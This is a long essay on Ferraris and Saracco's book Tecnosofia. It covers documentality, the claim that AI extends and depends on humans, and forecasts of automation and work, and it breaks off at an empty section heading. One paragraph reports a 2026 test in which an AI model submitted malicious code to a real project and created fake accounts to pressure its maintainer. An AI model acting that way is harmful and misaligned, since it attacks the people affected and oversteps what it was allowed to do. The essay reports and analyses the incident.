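# Artificial intelligence, automation and data in "Tecnosofia" by Maurizio Ferraris and Guido Saracco

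## The book, its authors and Ferraris's theory of documents

*Tecnosofia*, by Maurizio Ferraris and Guido Saracco, is an Italian book on the philosophy of technology. Its subtitle translates as "technology and humanism for a new science". Laterza published it in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ferraris and Saracco hold that technology has been part of human life from the beginning, that it does more good than harm, and that the data people leave on the web are a new kind of wealth that society could use. Their account of artificial intelligence relies heavily on a theory of documents that Ferraris had been working on for about fifteen years.

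Ferraris, born in 1956, teaches philosophy at the University of Turin and runs its Laboratory for Ontology. He began in hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, under the influence of Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of writing. He later became the best-known advocate of "new realism", the position that the world has a character of its own, independent of how people interpret it. The book reflects both phases in its fascination with writing and traces and its insistence that records are real things.

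Saracco, a chemical engineer, was rector of the Politecnico di Torino, the city's technical university, when the book appeared. He wanted engineering to take in the humanities, and he co-curated a public technology festival to that end. The university's guide to the festival has the motto "Tecnologia e umanità, tecnologia è umanità" ("Technology and humanity, technology is humanity").

### A building with a lift

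The book is organised like a building. It opens with a "ping pong" between the technologist and the philosopher, then moves to the ground floor, where the lift needs repair and the sections are arranged like a medical consultation, with pathology, physiology, pharmacy and therapy. Above this are nine floors and a terrace. Seven of the floors are "spheres", most of them paired with a form of capital. The top two each take half of the slogan that Karl Marx made famous.

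| Level | Name | Form of capital | Opening page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | A lift to repair | | 9 |
| 1 | Icnosphere (traces) | Technological | 25 |
| 2 | Infosphere | Semantic | 40 |
| 3 | Docusphere | Syntactic | 51 |
| 4 | Anthroposphere (human life) | Human | 60 |
| 5 | Biosphere | Ecological | 73 |
| 6 | Noosphere (knowledge) | Epistemological | 87 |
| 7 | Axiosphere (values) | "Heritage of humanity" | 103 |
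| 8 | "From each according to his abilities" | | 122 |
| 9 | "To each according to his needs" | | 143 |
| Terrace | Technodicy | | 162 |

("Technodicy" is a pun on theodicy, the attempt to justify God in the face of evil. Here technology stands in the dock.)

Judging by its headings, *Tecnosofia* is not mainly a book about artificial intelligence, which no chapter or section names in its title. The closest is a two-page section called "Intelligence", on page 43, between one on information and one on privacy. The subject also bears on the docusphere floor (pages 51 to 59), which covers capitalization, mobilization, value and surplus value, on the four pages about work from page 123, and on the four about webfare, or digital welfare, from page 139. Together these sections take up nineteen of roughly 160 pages, though headings are a rough guide and AI may well come up elsewhere.

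Laterza issued *Tecnosofia* as a new ebook on 20 June 2025. The contents list under the second ISBN matches the original down to the page numbers, so the reissue very probably reproduces the 2023 text, with nothing about the two years of AI development in between.

### The book and the manifesto

Ferraris dated his manifesto, *Webfare* (Ferraris, 2023), 23 May 2023, about three weeks after the typesetters finished the book's contents page. In it he proposed pooling the value of human data and spending it on people in need. Saracco did not sign it, yet its structure looks very like the book's. Ferraris goes through the icnosphere, infosphere, docusphere and anthroposphere in the same order as the book's first four floors. The four sections of the seventh floor (novelty, renewability, wealth, equity) return in the manifesto as the four marks of humanity's "heritage", a word Ferraris prefers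 to "capital" because he thinks human beings are the purpose of production and more than a replaceable means to it. The sixth floor, which runs from ontology through technology and epistemology to teleology, also resembles the four layers through which Ferraris has raw data pass to become knowledge.

The book's section on the biosphere has no counterpart in the manifesto. Neither do its five pages on "Knowledge and Innovation Communities", the European Union's name for partnerships between universities, research centres and companies. The contents list does not show who wrote each chapter. Saracco may have written the pages on these partnerships, since the subject suits a rector, but that is a guess.

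Ferraris and Saracco both put their names to a vocabulary, an order of topics and a favourable verdict on technology. The definitions behind the vocabulary, and the arguments that connect them, can be traced to Ferraris. Matching headings cannot show whether he used the same words in the joint book or Saracco talked him out of some of them.

Ferraris (2024) turned the manifesto into *Webfare*, a 112-page open-access book and the first volume in a series called "Technosophy". Despite the similar name, the series is not an English edition of *Tecnosofia*. According to the University of Bonn's *About the Technosophy Book Series*, it has six editors, and Saracco is not one of them.

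### Poison and remedy

The favourable verdict starts from the ambiguity of *pharmakon*, the Greek word behind "pharmacy", which means both poison and remedy. In Plato's *Phaedrus* a god offers writing to an Egyptian king as a drug for the memory, and the king replies that it will make people forgetful. Bianchini (2020), in *Farmacologia dell'era digitale*, traces Plato's distrust to the fact that a reader can understand a text without its author present, whereas Plato looked for truth in live conversation. Derrida took this criticism of writing as a founding case of what he named logocentrism, the prejudice in favour of the spoken word. *Pharmakon* is therefore a loaded term for a philosopher of documents like Ferraris, since writing, the first technology to be criticised in this way, is the one he most wants to defend.

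In the publisher's summary, Ferraris and Saracco grant that technology is both things but still favour it, for two reasons. Humanity has had technological ability since its origins, and that ability can preserve and multiply the value of material and cultural goods for future generations. The first reason doesn't show that technology is good, since violence is also as old as the species. It does show that a humanity without technology was never an option, so the choice is between uses of it. The positive judgement has to rest on the second reason, which is partly a claim about history and needs its own evidence.

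In *L'animale interdisciplinare*, Ferraris (2023) also explains why people reach the opposite verdict. He argues that those who fear a new technology tend to treat the one before it as natural. Critics now object to the web much as they objected to television thirty or forty years ago, and he imagines a parent telling a child to put the phone away and watch some TV. Martin Heidegger thought that the typewriter betrayed the purity of thought and that handwriting respected it, but Plato had accused handwriting of corrupting thought. These examples are a decent reason to distrust nostalgia, but a weak reason to think that present fears are mistaken. A history of exaggerated alarms does not show that the next one is exaggerated too, and Plato may have had a point about memory.

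### How a loan becomes a debt

Ferraris's theory of documents, which he calls documentality, is an account of what social things are made of. Mountains are physical objects and would exist without us. Numbers are ideal objects and have no place or date. Social things such as debts, marriages, elections and money are neither, because they begin and end at particular times and would not exist without people.

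Suppose Anna lends Bruno 1,000 euros and he promises to pay it back in June. This act between two people is soon over, but it is then recorded on a signed sheet of paper, in a bank's ledger or, between friends, only in their two memories, which Ferraris also accepts as a medium. From then on a debt exists. It is distinct from the conversation, which has ended, and seems distinct from the paper, which could have been used for something else. Anna can sell the debt, and it can gather interest. But if the paper burned and everyone involved forgot the loan, it is hard to see in what sense Bruno would still owe anything.

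Ferraris compresses this into a rule, "Object = Recorded Act", meaning that social objects result from social acts that people, or nowadays machines, have recorded on some medium. He opposes those he calls intentionalists, who think a debt exists because a community collectively treats it as existing. The American philosopher John Searle is the usual example. Ferraris complains that this view reduces social objects to reflections of what people have in mind. He asks why platforms would go to such trouble to collect data, and even give away their services to do it, if data only reflected human intentions.

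The loan example partly supports him. If Anna and Bruno both forget the loan but it is still in the bank's ledger, the debt stands. Yet a Babylonian clay tablet can still record a loan of barley and oblige nobody, because the courts and customs that once upheld it have gone. A debt seems to require a record, but also some continuing acceptance of that record, which was the intentionalist's point. The point about free services supports the theory even less. A platform can value clicks because they help it predict what someone will do next, just as a hunter values footprints, without any view on the nature of social objects.

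Documentality rests on a more general idea, hysteresis. Physicists use the term when, for example, a piece of iron stays magnetized after the magnet has gone. Ferraris uses it for the survival of any effect after its cause has ceased to act, and even writes that nothing exists without it. Fossati Levi (2023), in *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell'umano*, interviewed him about the idea, starting from his book *Documanità* (2021).

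Ferraris divides the process into recording, iteration, alteration and interruption, and a bank's loan business can illustrate all four. A contract fixes the borrower's promise (recording). The bank then uses the same form for ten thousand other customers with almost no extra effort (iteration), and for Ferraris this is where capital of every kind begins. Once enough contracts accumulate, the bank can see which borrowers tend to default, which no single contract could show, so a change of quantity has become a change of kind (alteration). Finally, the debt falls due (interruption). Ferraris holds that purpose appears only where a process stops, which is why he attributes purposes only to creatures that die. The same idea appears in what he calls the techno-anthropological circle, in which humans give machines their purposes and machines shape humans in turn.

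### When recording becomes automatic

For most of history, as Ferraris puts it, people talked with their mouths and had to use their hands, with pen and paper, if they wanted a record. Most acts therefore left no record. Online, communicating and recording are a single operation, so sending a message, looking up a train or pausing over a photograph produces a document. Ferraris regards this small technical fact, more than any growth in information, as the real novelty of the web.

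Ferraris (2021) had earlier made this case in *Web tolemaico e web copernicano*. There he called the approach that starts from information, represented by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, "Ptolemaic", and his own, which puts documents and their relation to human life at the centre, "Copernican". He credits Floridi's work and wants to go a step beyond it. The preface to *Documentalidad* (2023), a Spanish volume, says more bluntly that the web's main function is to record acts, so it is not surprising that it yields a little information and a great deal of disinformation, and that big data are simply "big documents". Ferraris and Martino (2018) had already coined the term "documediality" for the joining of documents with mass media, in *What is Documediality and why Traces, Documents and Archives are Normative*, and the joint book has a section on "the documedial" (p. 47).

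Ferraris derives his two main spheres from this. The infosphere is the content and services that serve to draw people onto the web, such as news, videos, maps and search results. Ferraris is clear that it offers no guarantee of truth. The docusphere is the far larger store of records people leave by using the infosphere. He pictures it as an ocean, with the infosphere as an island in it. In his example, a man searches for proof that the earth is flat and comes away with false information about astronomy. His search also gives the platform a detailed record of how a flat-earther behaves, which is worth more than the information he found.

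A parallel distinction applies to the data. Semantic data are those people produce on purpose, such as a post, an article or a photograph with a caption. Syntactic data are automatic records of behaviour, such as clicks, movements and purchases. If Bruno borrows his 1,000 euros through an app, what he types into the application form is semantic. He probably never thinks about the syntactic data, which include the hour at which he applied, the phone he used, the three other lenders he looked at first and the forty seconds he spent on the interest rate. Ferraris adds that syntactic data can become semantic when somebody processes them. Bruno's forty seconds mean nothing alone, but compared with a million other borrowers' pauses, they might indicate that he is worried about money.

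AI also enters the theory here, since Ferraris describes humanity's recorded behaviour as the archive from which artificial intelligence draws. The presentation of a later book by Ferraris (2025) turns this idea into a metaphor in which the web, AI and the archive itself all feed on blood, and that blood "is ours, and it must return to us".

A click may not really fit the formula. Bruno's promise was an act addressed to someone, and the record of it created an obligation, whereas his forty-second pause was addressed to nobody and obliged nobody. In earlier work, Ferraris distinguished "strong" documents, which are inscriptions of acts and make social objects in the full sense, from "weak" documents, which merely record facts. By that standard, most of the docusphere looks weak. In the manifesto, he includes weak documents by moving from the claim that nothing social exists without a text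 to its converse, that wherever there is a text, something social exists. The loan supports the first claim but not the second, which would make every entry in a server log a social object. Ferraris needs the second claim because, in his account, most of the new capital comes from clicks.

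## The philosophical argument that AI extends human beings and depends on them

Ferraris thinks clicks are worth collecting because they record something machines lack, such as the hunger of someone who searches for a pizzeria at midnight. He builds on this difference to argue that AI is the latest of the tools with which humans extend themselves, and that it would be pointless without humans. The argument is spread over several texts but can be reduced to five steps.

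1. Humans are organisms, and badly equipped ones, so they make up for their weaknesses with tools.
2. Tools get their purposes from human needs.
3. Only organisms have needs that cannot wait, because an organism that runs out of energy dies, whereas a machine just stops.
4. Machines, AI included, therefore have no ends of their own.
5. Without people, there would be no reason for the machines to run at all.

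In their joint book, Ferraris and Saracco devote six pages to needs, near the top of the building, and only two to intelligence. But the detailed reasoning comes from Ferraris alone, and Saracco may not accept all of it.

### The animal that keeps its stick

Other animals use tools too. Ferraris told Fossati Levi that a great ape may knock down fruit with a stick, but then leaves the stick under the tree. A human cleans it up and takes it along, so the effort that went into it isn't lost. Gorillas also don't use sticks as crutches, because they never fully adopted an upright posture, as humans did. Standing upright freed human hands for tools and mouths for talking, but it also meant that mothers could not carry a child until it was mature, so human babies are born immature and need other people for years. Ferraris adds that dolphins have bigger brains than humans, but they stayed in the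 water, where it is impossible to light a fire or write.

Ferraris criticises what he calls the "Rousseau syndrome", after the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Giacomini and Taddio (2021), in *Maurizio Ferraris. Documanità*, explain it as the belief that history has deformed a fixed human nature to which we ought to return. If humans have never existed without tools, they had no original pure state that AI could corrupt.

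The claim that AI extends human beings and depends on them is plausible as an account of its origins, but we can infer very little from it about any particular tool, because harmful tools such as lead water pipes also extended human beings.

### Flat batteries and dead trout

The most important step in the argument for AI is that organisms have needs and computers don't. Ferraris (2019), in *Responsività*, compares banknotes with trout. Banknotes left in a drawer for a year stay the same, but a trout left in a bucket for a year rots. A computer can be switched off and on again, whereas an organism that dies can't be restarted. In the interview with Fossati Levi, he adds that a computer with a flat battery doesn't suffer or fight another computer for its battery. The manifesto gives a political example. When lorries queued at the British border after Brexit, the threat to food supplies was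 urgent for people, but Ferraris points out that a food crisis wouldn't harm ChatGPT. It could also survive a blackout, provided that somebody survived who still wanted to use it.

On this account, purposes begin with that pressure, because an organism must look ahead to find food. But on its own, it has no aim beyond staying alive. Tools have more specific purposes, as a pen is for writing and a knife for cutting. Institutions do too, and people who grow up among them acquire new aims, such as getting a degree or getting married. Ferraris imagines Rousseau's natural man wanting to become an associate professor, which would be impossible without universities.

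In the techno-anthropological circle, humans give machines and institutions their purposes, and these in turn give humans purposes that go beyond survival. Ferraris thinks the circle also explains why only humans ask what the point of it all is. In his view, a program gives a computer its purpose, while an animal has no purpose and doesn't feel the lack of one. Humans take on aims from outside themselves and may fail to achieve them.

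But the circle raises a problem for the claim that AI has no ends of its own. The would-be professor also got his ambition from outside, through years of training. If that ambition counts as his, why doesn't a target that developers train into a machine count as the machine's? Ferraris can answer that the professor has a body that gets hungry and will die, so success matters to him, while nothing matters to the machine. That seems a good answer to the question of what matters to whom, but it leaves open whether a machine could persistently pursue a target without caring about it, and much of the worry about AI is about that possibility.

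This reasoning also has a gap. Everything we know for certain to have needs and purposes has a metabolism, but that doesn't show that having purposes requires one. Ferraris himself separates organisms from machines partly because organisms grow, then admits in brackets that neural networks and machine learning offer some analogy to growth.

### An archive of human life

Ferraris, though a defender of humanity, argued in 2019 that machines think, and that even an abacus does. He described intelligence as the part of us that is identical to an automaton, since it consists of recording, calculating and repeating. When a supermarket scanner fails to read a barcode, the cashier types in the number underneath. Ferraris thinks the cashier understands the price no better than the scanner does when it works, but differs from it in having a body, memories and probably people to love. He makes the same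 point about arithmetic to Fossati Levi, saying that anyone who says that six times six is thirty-six is reciting a rhyme from primary school, so human intelligence already contains a good deal of the artificial kind.

Because the web records what people do, AI can draw on an archive of traces of human life on a scale that no earlier culture had. Ferraris argued in 2019 that automatic translation had become possible because this stock of signs had grown enormously and people kept adding to it.

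Machines have to learn how humans behave by recording them, and Ferraris sees the history of consumer electronics as an expansion of this recording. The desktop computer recorded little more than office work. Laptops and social networks added leisure, the smartphone could record people wherever they carried it, and the smartwatch, worn against the skin, can record the workings of the body. He expects the next stage to be a "second skin" about three millimetres thick, which would let people feel virtual objects and let a platform record their every movement. He finds voice assistants unnecessary and annoying, but thinks they make sense as a way of gathering voices to improve dictation software.

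The archive fairly describes where large language models get their material, because their developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. It doesn't describe all of AI. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself, with the rules but no records of human games. Ferraris could still say that the purpose was human, since people invented Go and chose winning as the goal, but not that the machine had to learn its moves from people.

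Ferraris's own idea of hysteresis creates another difficulty. If traces outlast the people who left them, a system trained on those traces can keep working after those people stop contributing or die. AI may therefore depend entirely on what people did in the past but need little from most people alive today.

### Why Ferraris does not expect automatons

Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis* showed workers moving like parts of a machine. Ferraris considers the fear behind it outdated. He says eighteenth-century drill manuals did try to turn soldiers into cogs, and Fordism, the assembly-line factory system, gave people easier and duller tasks to suit the machinery. In both cases, technology was too crude to do without people who behaved mechanically. Once machines can do the mechanical tasks, nobody has a reason to make people do them, and humans become interesting for what is not mechanical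 about them.

He doesn't credit anyone with kindness here. The motive is "philanthroscopy", he writes, and not philanthropy: the aim is to observe people, and they show more of themselves at play than on duty. In the manifesto Ferraris lists what is left for them. Humans are useless as appendages of spades, lathes and typewriters, but irreplaceable as appendages of knives and forks, cinemas and novels. No AI will ever eat a pizza or want to go to a concert. (Whether that is much comfort to somebody who made a living at the lathe depends on evidence about work.)

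The old fear does seem to have been tied to a particular kind of machine. Still, Ferraris moves too quickly from the fact that companies want to record our behaviour to the conclusion that they have no interest in standardizing it. A company that sells predictions about people does better when their behaviour is easier to predict.

Technology can also change how people live without anyone intending it. Bellusci (2023), in *Critica del tecnocapitalismo*, contrasts it with a hammer, which nobody has to use just because they own one. He agrees that technology has no will of its own, but argues that it exercises a kind of power because it reorganizes daily life. If the local surgery takes bookings only through an app, its patients need a smartphone even if they don't want one. Ferraris's own account supports this point, since half of his circle consists of machines shaping people, but it doesn't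 guarantee that they will shape them well.

### Ends, choices and outcomes

"Agency" can mean at least three things: setting ends, choosing how to reach them, and controlling what happens. Ferraris's argument applies mainly to setting ends.

Bruno applied to a bank for 1,000 euros through an app. The bank's owners want to make money, and the software that assesses him wants nothing, as Ferraris says. But if the software turns him down and no employee ever looks at the case, the software made the choice, at least in any sense that Bruno would care about, even though somebody else set the goal.

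Ferraris cannot easily deny this, because he says in *Responsività* that people mostly decide without knowing enough and by following protocols, and that hospitals and armies are right to standardize the process. The one difference he allows is that a human being has a body, and with it emotions, fears and an instinct for survival, while a program can reject a loan application without any of these.

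AI can also do damage without hunger or the fear of death. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described a case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a July 2026 trial, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the institute says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), adds that the trial ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

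Ferraris replies that it is a fallacy to attribute aims and desires to machines, and he counts the fear that they will seize power as an example. He argues that a computer cannot be responsible for anything, and that pretending otherwise is like moving ten euros from your right pocket to your left and calling it a loan. On this view, the questions to ask about the July trial are who built the model, who connected it to the internet and who switched off the safeguards. This point is worth insisting on because it stops a company from blaming its software.

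The argument is a much weaker answer to the fear of losing control. A system that competently pursues the wrong target is dangerous whether or not it desires anything, just as the sea has no desires but people still need dykes. Knowing whom to blame afterwards doesn't make such a system easier to stop.

The dependence of machines on humanity doesn't help much either. Ferraris writes that the web would cease to exist one second after mankind disappeared, and that it depends on us as viruses depend on living beings. He takes this to give humans "incalculable power". But viruses can do without any particular host as long as there are others, and they often kill the ones they infect.

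The same goes for platforms and their users. If Bruno deletes his account, the company loses one customer among a billion, and Ferraris says that one person's data are worth little. *Salvare la pelle* (Fedriga, 2025) mentions a similar case from antiquity. Hero of Alexandria designed temple doors that opened by themselves when the sacred fire was lit, but slaves apparently went on opening them. The temples needed somebody to open the doors, but this gave no slave any bargaining power. Humanity's indispensability gives people bargaining power only if they can organize, and Ferraris wants his proposal on data to organize them.

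The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose approach to the web Ferraris labels "Ptolemaic", argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that systems like ChatGPT can carry out tasks successfully with no intelligence, and that AI has therefore separated the ability to act from the need to be intelligent. Ferraris, by contrast, held in 2019 that the machine has intelligence, as an abacus does, but lacks ends. They disagree less than this suggests, since neither thinks that the machine wants or understands anything in the way a person does. But Floridi's formula is more useful for Bruno's loan or the July trial, because it directs attention to what a system can do.

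Saracco seems less sure than Ferraris that the human role is safe. In the abstract of *Being a Technologist in the AI era* (2023), a talk announced for 1 December 2023 at the AI Heroes event, he calls AI a "dramatic challenge" for engineering. He says that the Politecnico is changing how it educates technologists so that humans remain decision-makers "as long as possible", and that this will also turn engineers from "nerds" into "creative humanists".

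The phrase "as long as possible" implies that the role might end, though a phrase in an abstract shouldn't be given too much weight. Ferraris's argument has no time limit, since people will have needs for as long as there are people. Both can be right, because Ferraris is talking about who sets the ends and Saracco about who makes the choices, so Ferraris's argument cannot settle Saracco's worry.

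### From need to skin

Ferraris has since moved the emphasis from need to the body and the will. His book *La pelle. Che cosa significa pensare nell'epoca dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Skin: what it means to think in the age of artificial intelligence", 2025) grew out of a theme he had tried out in 2023, when he wrote that humans are the only animals to have made skin into technology, first as clothing and tents and later as parchment. In *Archeologia dello spirito*, he describes the deepest thing in a human being as the interaction between skin and a technical device, "be it a stick or a smartwatch".

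According to Fedriga, *La pelle* makes skin the boundary where an organism meets the world, and where will begins. Artificial skin would not close the gap between a machine and an organism, because the machine would still have no need to survive. He also reports that the book takes a firmer line on thinking than Ferraris did in 2019, holding that emulating thought is not thinking, because thought arises from a body's wants. This clearly answers the question in the book's title, but partly by changing what "thinking" covers, so that an abacus, which counted as thinking in the earlier account, presumably no longer does.

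Fedriga sums up the difference by saying that a machine can continue a line but cannot start one. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a start. An AI agent given a broad assignment, such as repairing a piece of software, works out steps that nobody specified, and in that sense it starts many things, but it doesn't start the assignment itself. The newer formula therefore has the same limit as the older one and also holds best for setting goals.

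Fedriga writes that it makes some sense to fear that humans will forget they are human, but none to fear that machines will become human. Russo (2025), in *Pensare con la pelle. Tecnica, volontà e destino umano nell'era dell'AI*, likewise argues that the real challenge is what the accumulation of technology does to people and the environment, and treats talk of machine domination as alarmism. Ferraris had already raised the environmental concern with Fossati Levi, saying that humans were sawing off the branch they sit on. He is still impatient with alarm about new inventions. In *IA ed educazione*, a chapter in a book about schools, he responds to the questions people now ask about AI with "Ci risiamo" ("here we go again").

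## Automation and work: the forecasts and the labour-market evidence

Ferraris expects automation to replace the lathe operator. In the manifesto, he writes that the late-twentieth-century prophecy of the end of work is, for once, coming true. He calls this a "rarefaction" because he thinks production jobs will become scarcer without disappearing entirely.

Ferraris attributes this to the same recording of behaviour that fills his archive. In a 2021 article, he defines automation as teaching a machine to behave like a human, with dictation software as his example. As the recordings improve the software, fewer offices need a typist. He adds that people who fear their devices are spying on them keep using them anyway, and so help build the machines that will make them useless as workers.

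*Il welfare digitale cambierà la paura in legittima speranza di progresso*, a 2021 La Stampa interview by Silvia Francia, quotes him as saying that, other things being equal, a machine is always a better bargain than a human because it doesn't die, has no rights and never gets bored or hungry. He therefore expects drones to replace delivery riders before long too. "Always" is too strong, because somebody has to buy, power and repair the machine. The slaves who went on opening temple doors after Hero designed a mechanism to do it were presumably cheaper.

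Ferraris welcomes all this. He told Francia that he has never worked a day in his life, meaning that he enjoys what he does. He knows that billions of people can't say the same, and he wants machines to free them too. In his view, those who would like to bring back the factories want other people to work in them. He also points out that typing to dictation for eight hours a day on a modest salary would now count as a rubbish job.

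That seems right about the typing, but typing also earned the typist a salary. Having fewer jobs is welcome only if something replaces the lost income, which is the purpose of webfare. In 2021 Ferraris also proposed bringing people who lose their jobs into a cycle of social life, education and retraining, which he explicitly preferred to a basic income.

### Creation, destruction and mutation

Ferraris expects the new jobs to combine technical and relational skills. He rejects the common beliefs that the future of work belongs to technical and scientific specialists and that the middle class is about to disappear. He relies on "The Future of Skills in Italy", which he names without giving a reference. He very probably means *Il Futuro delle Competenze in Italia* (2021), by the consultancy EY, the staffing company ManpowerGroup and the education publisher Pearson, because it describes the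 same three kinds of change as he does and uses some of the same examples.

Creation happens when part of an old job becomes a job of its own. Designing a car's touchscreen and voice controls, for instance, may split off from general software design because it requires some psychology. Destruction happens when old jobs merge into a new one. EY, ManpowerGroup and Pearson expect the assembly trades to merge into a single occupation of setting up, maintaining and repairing assembly robots. In mutation, an occupation survives by copying skills from others. Ferraris thinks vaccine research copied skills from computing, and that vaccines would otherwise have taken longer to arrive.

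None of this shows how many people will have the new jobs. One technician might look after robots that replaced thirty assemblers, and the merged job would still count as a new occupation.

The Italian study also only partly supports Ferraris against the specialists. Of the thirty occupations with the strongest expected growth, seventeen relate directly to computing and technology, five to education and three to helping people find work. But three of the five skills most consistently associated with growth are listening to other people, understanding their reactions and coordinating with them. On these figures, social skills look useful even for programmers, but so does technical specialization, which Ferraris was too quick to dismiss.

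### Where the percentages come from

Ferraris also relies on a more famous forecast. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47 per cent of US employment was at risk of computerization. Both work at Oxford, and Osborne specializes in machine learning.

*The Future of Employment* estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first chose 70 occupations about which they felt confident, and gave each a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then described all 702 occupations using nine ratings from a US government database. The ratings covered perceiving and handling objects, being creative and dealing with people, all of which machines did badly. An algorithm learned which ratings went with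 a 1 and used the pattern to give every occupation a probability. Dishwashers had a higher probability because they need little social intelligence, unlike public relations specialists. Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation with a probability above 0.7 as at high risk.

The result is a ranking of jobs by what engineers in 2013 thought machines could do. The two researchers later explained in the Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* that machines could do these jobs "in principle". Whether an employer replaces anyone also depends on wages, equipment prices, the law and what customers will accept.

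The best-known criticism came from the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn in 2016. They objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that many do at least some tasks that machines can't. By looking at the tasks of individual workers, they estimated that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 OECD countries were at high risk.

Ten years after their forecast, Frey and Osborne replied in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that counting tasks does not capture how automation happens. Lamplighters lost their jobs because engineers changed the lighting, not because anyone built a robot to climb lampposts. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the low figure, but it also makes any precise figure less credible, since nobody can list such redesigns in advance.

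The lamplighters are a problem for Ferraris too, because their jobs disappeared without anybody recording how they worked. Machines can replace people without imitating them. But his view fits Frey and Osborne's account of many newer cases. In 2013 they argued that computers could already take over almost any task outside the three difficult areas if somebody gathered enough data. They described how developers of self-driving cars collected records of human driving to predict what a driver would do.

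The Italian forecast is closer to a structured opinion poll. EY, ManpowerGroup and Pearson used workshops, webinars and a chatbot game to ask labour-market experts, workers, students, pensioners and unemployed people about the effects of fourteen large trends. Their software combined the answers with official statistics, and the resulting forecast was very similar to the experts' own. The students, by contrast, thought that 593 of the 793 occupations would stay as they were. The method derives from a 2017 study that Osborne co-wrote, so Ferraris's two sources are not independent of each other.

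Maurizio Laganà, in *Il futuro delle competenze in Italia e l'approccio di Manpower nell'era dell'AI*, gives later ManpowerGroup figures, also for 793 occupations.

| What the forecast counts | Shrinking | Stable | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, EY, ManpowerGroup and Pearson | 43.5% | 20.3% | 36.2% |
| People working in them | 36.5% | 30.9% | 32.6% |
| Occupations, Laganà | 41.7% | 20.1% | 38.1% |

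The Italian figure of 43.5 per cent and the American 47 per cent measure different things. A "shrinking" occupation is one for which the forecasters expect less demand by 2030, for any reason, and technology accounted for only about a fifth of the total effect. Laganà lists telephone sales among the steepest declines, at only 6.3 per cent.

According to TLC World's *Lavoro e intelligenza artificiale*, a follow-up by EY, ManpowerGroup and Sanoma Italia dealt with AI directly. It forecast that demand for labour in Italy would keep growing, but more slowly, with losses among technicians, plant operators, logistics workers and office staff who handle data. These expected losses are consistent with Ferraris's remark that automation has hollowed out the middle of the pay scale, but harder to reconcile with his confidence in the middle class.

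### Saracco on professors and factories

Saracco's prediction for office work was blunter than either forecast. While still rector, he said on A Guy with Scarf's podcast *AI Heroes* that generative AI would change many jobs "in a very fast way" and replace white-collar workers too. He wanted to start with teachers, because he said nothing else would work unless professors understood ChatGPT and what it meant for their subjects. The Politecnico was therefore setting up courses for them. It was also hiring more social scientists and humanities scholars, so that engineers would understand the problems they were trying to solve and the effects of their solutions.

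The joint book has the same emphasis, with more pages on education than on work. In *Le Università come nuovi propulsori sociali*, his address for the 2022/23 academic year, Saracco wants public authorities, unions and bank foundations to join universities and companies in the book's "knowledge and innovation communities". These would train people (including those already in work), do applied research, share knowledge with the public and help firms innovate. His examples come from Turin, whose population has fallen from 1.2 million in 1974, at the height of Fiat's power, to about 850,000. At Mirafiori, where the Politecnico already trained car designers and engineers, he planned another 16,000 square metres for teaching, laboratories and start-ups.

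Saracco expected the communities to help with three Italian weaknesses. Workers often lack the skills that firms want, small firms can't afford much research, and graduates start work late. By his account, an Italian typically finds a fairly regular job just before turning thirty, when an English person already has about eight years of experience. He also warned that putting a community in every province, or letting the communities live on subsidies permanently, would spoil the idea.

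The need for training seems real. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI by 2030 will change 39 per cent skills*, ManpowerGroup expects 39 per cent of core skills to change by 2030, while fewer than half of workers have had recent training. But Saracco designed his remedy for employers who can't fill vacancies. If software does the work and the vacancies disappear, better-trained graduates will compete for fewer jobs. Speed is also a problem, because an Italian engineering degree takes five years and Saracco himself expects the jobs to change faster than that.

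### How far the thinning has gone

People close to Ferraris have noted that an earlier forecast of this kind failed. *Che fare?* (2025), Scienza Nuova's programme for a webfare conference where Saracco joined the panel on work, recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week for our time. It calls the prediction spectacularly wrong and points to the delivery riders who fill the streets.

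Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, forecasts in *2025 skills forecast Italy* (2025) that Italian employment will grow by about 0.3 per cent a year to 2030, the same rate as in the EU as a whole. That doesn't look like the end of work either, though it is another forecast, and slow overall growth could hide the fall in office jobs that Saracco expects. Giorgia Passerini and Seghezzi (2026), reviewing the research for the Italian labour-studies association ADAPT, conclude that exposure to AI does not automatically mean losing a job. Much depends on whether AI replaces people or helps them, and on what new tasks appear. They also argue that AI changes who gets access to experience. If firms give beginners' work to AI and hire fewer beginners, this may be the most serious effect, because experienced staff in ten years' time can only come from today's beginners. The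 effect would be hard to trace to AI, though, because firms that are short of money also stop hiring beginners, and employment totals would look the same in both cases.

Creative work has not proved as safe as Frey and Osborne predicted. In 2013 they put journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk of automation, and thought machines were unlikely to do highly creative jobs for a decade or two. Within ten years, chatbots were writing essays and code. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne ask whether they had underestimated the machines, and answer that AI recombines existing styles but would not have come up with Marcel Duchamp's urinal. They also suspected that language models were already near their limit, which now looks wrong. At Politecnico di Torino's *Alumni Convention* (2023), the physicist Mario Rasetti likewise assured the audience that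 originality would remain human.

Perhaps so, but few people earn their living through originality like Duchamp's. An illustrator can lose a commission to a program whose work is merely good enough. In *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne expect creative professionals to keep their jobs but face more competition and possibly lower pay.

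They now distinguish, within relational work, between meeting people in person and communicating with them remotely. They expect telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre staff to disappear, but they expect humans to keep the long-standing relationships that depend on meeting in person. Ferraris's "relational" skills need the same qualification, because a helpline agent deals with people all day, as a bedside nurse does, but is much easier to replace.

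### Who buys what the machines make?

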